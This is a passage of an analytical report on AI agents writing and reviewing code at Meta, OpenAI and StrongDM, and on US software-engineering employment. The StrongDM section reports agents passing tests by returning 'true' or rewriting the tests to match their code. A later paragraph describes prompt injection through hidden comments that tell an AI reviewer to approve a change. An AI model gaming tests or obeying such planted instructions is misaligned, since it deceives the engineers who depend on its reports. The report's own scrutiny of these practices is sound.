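RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the diff. Some diffs come from scripts that apply a fixed rule, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. Engineers approve the script once, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the AI review. A language model writes other bulk edits, and because each one can differ, each has to pass every check. RACER, Meta's coding agent, writes a third group by following "runbooks", which are saved instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. People write the remaining diffs and may have used AI to do so.

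RADAR next checks eligibility. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything that already requires an extra review. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and few of them have been reverted or rejected. A human author must belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns handling urgent problems, and must have either a suitable job or more than ten diffs in the past year.

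A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and ranks it against other diffs. Each source has its own threshold:

| Source of the diff | Diffs that qualify on risk | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | All (no risk score) | Engineers approve the script in advance |
| Bulk edit by a language model | Safest 20% | Engineers vet the set-up |
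| RACER runbook | Safest 50% with a strong record, otherwise safest 20% | Daily cap of 10 to 2,000 diffs; Meta can block a runbook permanently |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | Certain files and phrases rule a diff out |

Departments can change these thresholds. One has in effect switched off the risk score for diffs written by bots and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

That reviewer, a language model, reads the code itself and sorts each change into a safe category, such as reformatting or added tests, or a risky one, such as a security hole or logic error. It approves the diff only if every change is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Meta's automatic tests must also give acceptable results. A bot's diff then waits for a set period before it merges, so a person can still reject it.

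Diffs from human authors go through two rounds of review. A diff that passes the first can merge immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A diff that also passes the stricter second round can skip that later review. Authors can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

### Fewer reverts and incidents, from safer changes

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. Its diffs were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues do not give the underlying rates.

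These ratios do not show that RADAR reviews better than people, because Meta chose the diffs for their low risk. Suppose ordinary diffs cause 50 incidents per 100,000 after human review, and RADAR's diffs cause one. If people had reviewed RADAR's diffs, the rate might have been only 0.5 per 100,000. RADAR's incident rate would then be a fiftieth of the rate for ordinary diffs, but twice the rate with human review of the same diffs.

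The risk score alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of diffs include 60% of the diffs that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the riskiest group, whoever reviewed them. RADAR accepts a narrower group than that 90% and removes more diffs at each later stage.

The reported revert and incident rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because Adams and colleagues give them as shares of the diffs it reviewed, and it merged only 62% of those. If none of the rest ever merged, RADAR's revert rate per merged diff would be just over half that of non-RADAR diffs, and its incident rate about one thirty-first. The true ratios probably lie between these and the reported ones, because people will have approved some of the diffs that RADAR turned down.

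A footnote provides better evidence. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is the right question to address, but the experts were judging their own company's system after the fact. Meta could test their conclusion by sending a random sample of the diffs RADAR approved to human reviewers and counting the faults they find.

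Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, but Adams and colleagues report no approval rate from before the change. They say safety did not suffer, but their safety figures pool diffs from both periods, so a rise in incidents after the change could go unnoticed.

It is unclear how much review work RADAR saves. Meta was worried about growth in the diffs that people merged, which face the strictest default threshold. About 26.3% of diffs passed the first round for human authors. Even if that share applied to every human-written diff and Meta waived all the later reviews, reviewers would still have 11% more diffs per developer than a year earlier (1.51 × 0.737 = 1.11), each about twice as long. RADAR can save more work on bots' diffs, but some of those are routine clean-up that Meta might not have done if people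 had to review it.

### What "over 330%" could mean

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human review. A time cannot fall by more than 100%, and they give no figure in hours.

The most likely explanation is that they divided the difference by RADAR's time instead of the human time. Human-reviewed diffs would then take 4.3 times as long as RADAR's, so a median of ten hours would fall to about 2.3, a reduction of 77%. If they meant that human review took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70%.

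The median time diffs spent waiting for review and in review fell by only 35%. One possible reason for the difference is that RADAR merges approved diffs itself, while a human author may leave an approved diff unmerged overnight. Neither figure measures the hours reviewers worked. Simple diffs would probably close faster than average even under human review, and Adams and colleagues do not describe their method in enough detail to show how far they corrected for this.

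### OpenAI's million-line product

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started building an internal software product with the rule that nobody would write code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users. Three engineers directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo, who works on the team, estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

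The agent reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. People may review pull requests but do not have to. Agents can start the application, click through it and read its logs. Automatic rules stop them from connecting parts of the code that should stay separate.

These AI reviewers are told to lean towards merging and to leave out minor problems, and the agent that wrote the code can dispute or postpone their comments. The team added these rules because the agent at first accepted every comment, and it and the reviewers sometimes failed to settle on a version, Lopopolo said in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview.

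People still decide what to build, turn users' feedback into requirements and judge the results. Most human code review now happens after the merge, when Lopopolo reads a sample to see where the agents are performing poorly. A person must also approve a basic test of the application before each release. When an agent fails, engineers look for the missing tool or instruction and have Codex add it. Little of this oversight would appear in a record of code reviews.

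At first, the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote its standards into the repository and had agents look for violations. People can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute. If Lopopolo's estimate is right and includes those Fridays, a job that takes 100 hours by hand would still have taken only ten, including two for cleanup.

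The team made this estimate itself, however, and METR's first trial showed that developers can be very wrong about how much time they save. Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half he worked ten times slower than he would have by hand, because the agents lacked the tools they needed.

By January, each engineer was producing five to ten pull requests a day and found switching between agents exhausting. The team built a system called Symphony to manage the agents. When a finished change reaches a person, they either accept it or have the system delete it and start again, so nobody has to spend time repairing a bad change.

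OpenAI's team grew from three engineers to seven, and output per engineer rose. Lopopolo does not describe the new team members as reviewers, and they may have come from elsewhere in the company.

The project had advantages that most company software lacks. It began with an empty repository, so the team could organise everything to suit the agents. It is also an application released in versions, not a service that has to run without interruption. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without similar investment, and he does not know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

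### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's chief technology officer gives two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, places the team at the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, where nobody looks at the code. The name refers to factories where robots work with the lights off.

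Ordinary tests were not enough to replace review, because the agents found ways to pass them without writing working code. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or could rewrite the test to match its code. The team now relies on scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase so the agent writing the code cannot tailor its work to them. A language model judges the results, and the team estimates the share of attempts that would satisfy a user.

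To run these scenarios, the team built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The team can test thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. McCarthy says such imitations used to cost too much to consider.

The method moves human judgement from the code to the specifications and scenarios. How well it works depends on how fully the scenarios cover what can go wrong. If 1,000 varied attempts all succeed, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar attempts would fail. But the team learns nothing about attacks that no scenario includes, which is a serious gap for security software. McCarthy gives no figures for faults, incidents or time saved, so his account doesn't show how well the method works.

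### What the AI costs

McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on AI per engineer. Lopopolo considers it close to negligent to use fewer than a billion tokens (the units of text that models process) a day. Latent Space's hosts put the cost of a billion tokens at roughly $2,000–3,000. This spending pays for agents to both write and check the code, and neither team says what share goes to checking.

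OpenAI's researchers have quickly increased their spending on AI. Mink reports in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026. By November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), the median was $2,400. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000.

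The table shows how much more productive a person has to become to cover these sums. It uses the same invented cost as before, $15,000 a month for an engineer, and assumes 21 working days a month.

| | AI spending per person per day | Productivity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the doubling target, April 2026 | $41 | 1.06 times |
| StrongDM's recommended minimum | $1,000 | 2.4 times |
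| Median OpenAI researcher | $2,400 | 4.4 times |
| A billion tokens a day | $2,000–3,000 | 3.8–5.2 times |
| Heaviest users at OpenAI | $23,000 | 33 times |

If Lopopolo's team really works ten times as fast, it saves about half the cost of its software even at $3,000 a day. A team that became only twice as fast would lose money at any of the last four levels. The figures for OpenAI overstate the speedup needed to break even, because they use list prices, which OpenAI does not pay for its own models, and assume that a researcher costs $15,000 a month, when the real cost is probably far higher.

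### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task alone

OpenAI's November figures also suggest that its agents still need human help with many research tasks. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

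The success rate limits how long a person can spend on oversight before delegation stops saving time. Suppose an engineer gives the agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed. Delegation saves time if briefing and checking take less than the success rate multiplied by three hours. At a 46% success rate, the limit is about 83 minutes, compared with 41 minutes at March's rate. At 25%, it is 45 minutes.

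This way of counting failures is pessimistic, because an agent that needs one hint counts as having failed even if it did most of the work. These are also research tasks at a company with unusually good access to AI, so the rates may not apply to a bank's payment system. The rates show why the same company can let agents merge code in one project and still need people to take over in another.

### Agents that review their own code

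AI review is now common elsewhere, but companies have mostly added it to human review rather than replacing human review with it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

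In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 29% of them work at organisations that use both kinds of review (47 + 82 − 100). The 47% is therefore not the share of companies that have removed people from review. It also doesn't distinguish agents that reread their own work from fresh copies that haven't seen how the code was written. CodeRabbit sells a separate reviewer, so it stands to gain from concern about both practices.

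A company can keep human reviewers without getting thorough reviews. When asked how well they understand AI-written changes, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production, while 30% said it tracks token use. Without tracking defects, most of these organisations could not tell whether replacing a human reviewer had made their software worse.

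CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review. Engineers decide when to ask for a review, and the company records the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who releases risky changes without asking for a review must accept a human reviewer until their record improves.

### The argument for ending mandatory review

*The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, provides the theory behind such practices. Monperrus calls combining AI authors with mandatory human reviewers a dead end, and would have people review only high-risk changes. He also argues that companies lose less than they think when they stop requiring human review. Earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers seldom catch deep logic errors, and that most comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. Agents can enforce style,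 and they can read the tests and the history of every function as well as the change itself. Their reviews cost little and can run at any hour.

The evidence partly supports this. At the company with the doubling target, AI review overtook human review and the revert rate did not rise. But at Chen and Stratton's 655 firms, human reviews became slower and drew more comments, so human review had become a bottleneck but not a formality. LeadDev's 82% also suggests the arrangement can last longer than Monperrus expects, even if it is inefficient.

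The older research on review also weakens one of his arguments. If the main benefit of review is that people learn about the system, an agent that finds more bugs does not replace that benefit. Monperrus suggests that agents can write explanations of each change, but he accepts that companies will need pair programming and mentoring to keep up informal learning. Both take engineers' time, so part of the saving from replacing human review would disappear. Adams and colleagues think Meta loses little of this learning at present, because RADAR's diffs are unlike the ones people usually review, but they expect this could change as RADAR takes on more.

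Someone who submits a change can also hide instructions in a comment or a name in the code, telling an AI reviewer to approve it, an attack that does not work on people. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence. The danger is greatest where strangers can submit code, but it also exists inside a company if an agent copies text from an outside source.

### The case for human responsibility

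Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from two organisations that require human review of every pull request, on grounds of security and human responsibility. One is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, and the other is Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of the Linux operating system. Companies can ignore OWASP's guideline because it is only advice, but Debian can refuse code from contributors who break its rules.

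Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) applies the concern about responsibility to StrongDM. It argues that treating human review as an obstacle overturns the usual way of deciding who is responsible for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. If a security product fails, its customers will want to know who judged it safe, and "the scenarios passed" does not identify anyone.

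Monperrus replies that line-by-line review was never the right place for such judgements. A company should decide whether to collect more data about users, for example, when it plans a feature, before anyone writes the code.

A company can hold someone responsible for code without making a second person read every change. Meta, for example, requires authors to belong to an on-call rotation before RADAR can approve their diffs, since the people who merge the code may have to get up at night to repair it. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was chosen by 48% of respondents, and only 14% chose the person who approved it.

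Holding the author responsible is a weak safeguard on its own, though, if the author does not understand what they are releasing. It also does not protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, as a second reader does. That is a good reason to keep human approval for code that controls payments or access, however capable the AI reviewer is.

The case for a universal rule is much weaker for routine changes. A company that makes three times as many changes under a rule like Debian's needs three times as many human reviews. To keep the number of reviews level, it would have to exempt two-thirds of its changes. It would have to exempt even more to keep the hours level, because the exempt changes are usually the easy ones. Meta's method at least ties each exemption to a record of safe changes and withdraws it after an incident. StrongDM exempts every change, although a missed fault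 in its product could be very expensive, and it has published no fault rates that would justify this.

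## Jobs for software engineers in the United States

If checking AI-written code creates jobs, they should eventually appear in national figures. US employers advertised more software jobs in mid-2026 than in early 2025, mostly for senior engineers. But they have hired fewer engineers every year since 2022, and employment among the youngest developers has fallen sharply. There is little sign in these figures that companies are hiring people to supervise AI, although most of the figures do not show what work engineers do.

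### Vacancies, hires and pay since 2022

Software development had the largest boom and bust of any field on the job site Indeed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). The table combines that account with two readings from *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. It also includes a later reading from Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group.

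| Date | Software vacancies (February 2020 = 100) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 peak | more than 200 | The Pragmatic Engineer |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | FRED |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | FRED |
| June 2026 | about 72.5 | Indeed Hiring Lab |

Vacancies for software engineers rose almost 15% from late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, to mid-2026, while total vacancies fell 7%. But this rise has reversed less than a tenth of the earlier fall in vacancies for software engineers.

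Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Vacancies have risen, but the rise may be ending. Technology companies had only 2.5% more open engineering jobs in November 2026 than a year earlier, and fewer than in March.

Since January 2024, these openings have increased by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. But he counts openings worldwide and hires only in the United States, so companies may be filling more of the jobs abroad. Some employers also advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. For both reasons, openings are weaker evidence of new jobs than hires are.

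CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports an analysis by CompTIA, a US technology trade association, of official statistics for July 2026. Employment in technology occupations fell by about 26,000 that month, but the unemployment rate for these workers also fell, from 2.9% to 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for the whole country. According to the article, this suggests that people who lose technology jobs soon find others. Employment and the unemployment rate would also both fall if people left the field or stopped looking for work. The figures cover support staff and other technology workers as well as engineers, and one month's change is weak evidence of a trend.

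Later reports were more positive. Employers' demand for technology workers reached a three-year high in September, according to CompTIA (2026). By early December, employers outside the technology sector were adding technology workers, and hiring activity was well ahead of the previous year, according to CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026). CompTIA sells professional certificates to technology workers, so it benefits when the field looks attractive.

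Advertised pay in software development was 2.1% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), which is no sign of a general shortage. Employers competing for scarce reviewers would probably have had to raise advertised pay by more, at least for senior people, but an average for all developers could hide that.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

The downturn in jobs for software engineers began before AI could write much software. Vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI were already falling when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Several other things had also changed for software companies around that time.

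Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to pay engineers now for products that would earn money years later. Many companies had also hired too many people during the boom. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive in late 2025 that this overstaffing was part of the reason for weak technology hiring, along with more recent AI adoption. Starting in 2022, a change to Section 174 of the tax code also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid it. A company that spent all its revenue on developers could owe tax even though it had made no profit. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

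The recovery is just as hard to attribute. The Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing of Claude Code's release a coincidence that "cannot be ignored", but says this does not prove that the release caused the recovery. The restored tax deduction came months after vacancies started to rise, and it cannot explain why software's share of vacancies also grew in most of the other large economies the lab examined. But the share did not rise in Germany or France, where companies could buy the same AI tools. The lab suggests that English-speaking countries may have adopted agents sooner.

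### Young workers in payroll records

To separate the effect of AI from these other causes, researchers compare workers whose jobs AI affects to different degrees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 through June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks.

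Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19). By the same measure, the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and 16%, but used a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to each firm.

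Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for other ways in which the occupations differ:

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points (borderline) |
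| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, as the researchers had also argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Adjusting for education halves it, and it is unclear whether this adjustment is right. AI may replace knowledge that people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if employers want fewer young graduates for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better.

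ADP's customers may also differ from other employers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, where it could have been due to chance. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method with payroll data and still found a link.

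Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated in July 2026, shows that employment of software developers has fallen sharply at ages 22–25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown at older ages. Companies would produce this pattern if they wanted experienced people to check AI's work, but a plain hiring freeze would produce a similar one, because existing employees get older and after four years nobody who was there at the start is still under 26. The payroll records show that the gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in AI-exposed jobs have become less likely to leave them.

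The main result hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations. This is good evidence that the slump in technology did not produce the pattern in other office jobs. It does not show how much of the decline among young software developers is due to AI, because over-hiring and the tax change may have affected those developers in particular. According to the dashboard, with the fullest set of adjustments, the declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

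Base pay has changed far less than employment. For a time, it grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22–25 than for older ones, whereas a shortage of senior reviewers would have made older developers' pay grow faster. However, the pay records exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of a senior engineer's pay at some companies.

### Junior and senior jobs at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms instead of occupations. The May 2026 version of the paper uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 281,111 US firms through March 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. Only 3.7% of the firms did so, but they are large and account for 16% of the jobs in the data.

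Until the end of 2022, junior employment at adopters followed the same path as at other firms. Over the next six quarters it fell by about 9% relative to the other firms. Another comparison, measured from each firm's first integrator advertisement, gives a fall of 8% after eight quarters. Slower hiring was again the cause, since juniors at adopters also became less likely to leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment at adopters reacts more strongly than elsewhere to unexpected changes in interest rates.

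The results for senior staff are more relevant to oversight. Senior employment grew faster at adopters than at other firms from 2015 onwards, and the trend did not change after 2022. If supervising AI had created many senior jobs at these firms, growth should have sped up. The study could have missed a small increase, because it counts everyone from associate level upwards as senior. It also ends a month after Claude Code's release, so it covers almost none of the period in which companies have used coding agents.

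Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when AI could do little of a junior engineer's job unaided, so a need for reviewers is unlikely to explain the fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected to automate the work later and preferred to stop hiring rather than dismiss people afterwards. If those firms expected too much of AI, some of the junior jobs may come back.

### Why checking favours senior engineers

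Agents could still raise demand for senior engineers while lowering it for juniors. In the worked example of a company that makes 100 changes a month, suppose that juniors do the author's work and seniors do the reviewing:

| Hours a month | By hand | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors: writing, or briefing, checking and repair | 600 | 325 | −46% |
| Seniors: review | 100 | 150 | +50% |

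To keep its juniors busy full-time, the company would have to make 85% more changes, which would take 277 hours of senior review. If it cannot get that much senior review, it does not need all its juniors, even when there is plenty of software left to build. Juniors are even worse off if seniors brief the agents themselves.

AI's effect on jobs depends on how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do and how its abilities are spread over those tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied US firms from 2010 to 2023 and measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely the firm's AI applications matched its tasks. Over five years, an occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between jobs in the data), but rose by about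 7.5% when its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks.

As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, concentration helps because workers can move their time to the tasks that AI doesn't do. A tool that writes most of the code frees an engineer for design, testing and review, while one that does a quarter of each task may save as much time in total but leaves no task untouched for the engineer to move to. If a coding tool raised both average exposure and concentration by one standard deviation, engineers' share of employment would fall by about 8% (0.855 × 1.075 = 0.92), a little over half the fall from average exposure alone.

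The same AI coding tool affects junior and senior engineers differently. Writing code may fill most of a junior's week, so their average exposure to AI is high. Seniors are more protected because coding is only one of their several tasks, which keeps their exposure lower and concentrated in that task. They would lose this protection if AI also took over review, because their exposure would then be higher and spread across more tasks. This shift has begun at the company with the doubling target, where AI reviews most pull requests.

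These estimates come almost entirely from the years before generative AI, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for its size today. They also describe an occupation's share of jobs within a firm rather than the number of jobs. Hampole and colleagues found that firms grew faster after adopting AI, which offset most of the loss. Demand for cheaper software could have a similar effect if it is elastic enough.

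In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3% of software vacancies were for senior roles and 4.5% were for entry-level ones, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Across technology jobs, the senior share grew by 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one.

The recent recovery in software vacancies has kept the existing preference for senior engineers without adding much to it. Indeed also describes the recovery as concentrated in senior roles, because they supplied 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. But if senior roles make up 69% of all software vacancies, they would supply about 69% of an evenly spread increase. Total vacancies grew by 14%, so senior vacancies grew by roughly 14% and the others by 13%.

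### Vacancies that mention AI, and what employers say

An engineer whose job is to review agents' code may have the same title as before, so counts of job titles will miss much of this work. The available counts of AI-related vacancies include too much other work, because such a job could involve reviewing an agent's code, building a chatbot or just using a coding assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software vacancies on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026, and that jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the past year's increase.

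Hosseini and Lichtinger counted 131,845 "integrator" advertisements among almost 200 million job advertisements between 2021 and early 2025, or about one in 1,500. These jobs would not exist without AI, but they involve putting AI into use, not checking the code it writes. The count also covers all kinds of business.

*Code Faster Today … Fail Faster Tomorrow?* (IEEE Computer Society, 2026) reports a study of 304,362 AI-written commits, more than 15% of which introduced a problem with quality, security or maintainability. About a quarter of the problems were still in the latest version of the code. Someone had fixed the rest or replaced the code, but this could have happened without anyone being employed specifically to repair AI code. To show that repair creates jobs, one would have to find vacancies that list it as a duty and check that the employer's total number of engineers rose.

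Employers' own explanations need the same caution, because a company that had over-hired could find it more flattering to cite AI than to admit its mistake. Hosseini and Lichtinger collected examples of prominent US companies that changed their hiring in early 2023 and gave AI as the reason. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, cites its backlog as a reason to keep its developers. Employers' predictions have been unreliable too. In an April 2024 survey that Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite, 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI, but in the payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs have since become less likely to leave or lose them.

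Chen and Stratton found no significant change in engineering employment. This is better evidence than any single announcement, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that companies hired some new reviewers.

### Forrester's forecast for senior hiring

The research firm Forrester predicted that the time needed to hire a senior developer would double in 2026, as companies looked for people able to review and govern complex code. The IEEE Computer Society, which sells a certificate for junior engineers, repeated the forecast in July as a reason to train them.

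Rachitsky's figures allow a rough check, because the average time a vacancy stays open is about equal to the number of open vacancies divided by the number of hires per month. With 44% more openings and 17% fewer hires since January 2024, that time would have grown to about 1.7 times its January 2024 level. But openings rose by only 2.5% in the latest year, so hires would have had to fall by about half in that year for the time to double. That is hard to reconcile with a 17% drop since January 2024.

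So the forecast was probably too high for engineers in general. This check is limited because the hiring data stop in April 2026 and the two series cover different countries. It also doesn't measure senior engineers separately, and a bank looking for someone who knows its type of payment system may well have waited twice as long as before.

### Where future reviewers will come from

If the shortage of reviewers that Catalini and colleagues predict does come, it will take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 reviewers, 5% of them leave each year, and a junior needs five years of experience to replace one. The industry needs 50 new reviewers a year. If it cuts junior hiring by a fifth, the number of reviewers stays at 1,000 for five years, because the juniors it already has fill the gaps. It still has about 955 reviewers after ten years, and the number falls towards 800 only in the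 very long run. If the industry later hires more juniors, the first of them will take five years to be ready.

In spring 2025, enrolment in computing was down 8.4% at four-year colleges and 11.2% at two-year colleges, and Forrester expected a 20% drop in computer science enrolment. Some students may be avoiding the field because junior jobs are scarce, which would leave fewer graduates available if companies want to hire again.

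The calculation assumes that training takes as long as it does now and that the industry will need the same number of reviewers. AI might shorten the training, or do enough of the review that 800 people are enough. Companies can also promote their current juniors sooner, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found a small rise in promotions at firms that adopted AI. But early promotion uses up the supply of juniors faster unless companies hire replacements. Each company has a reason to leave that hiring to others, because an engineer it has trained for five years can leave for a competitor that paid nothing toward the training.
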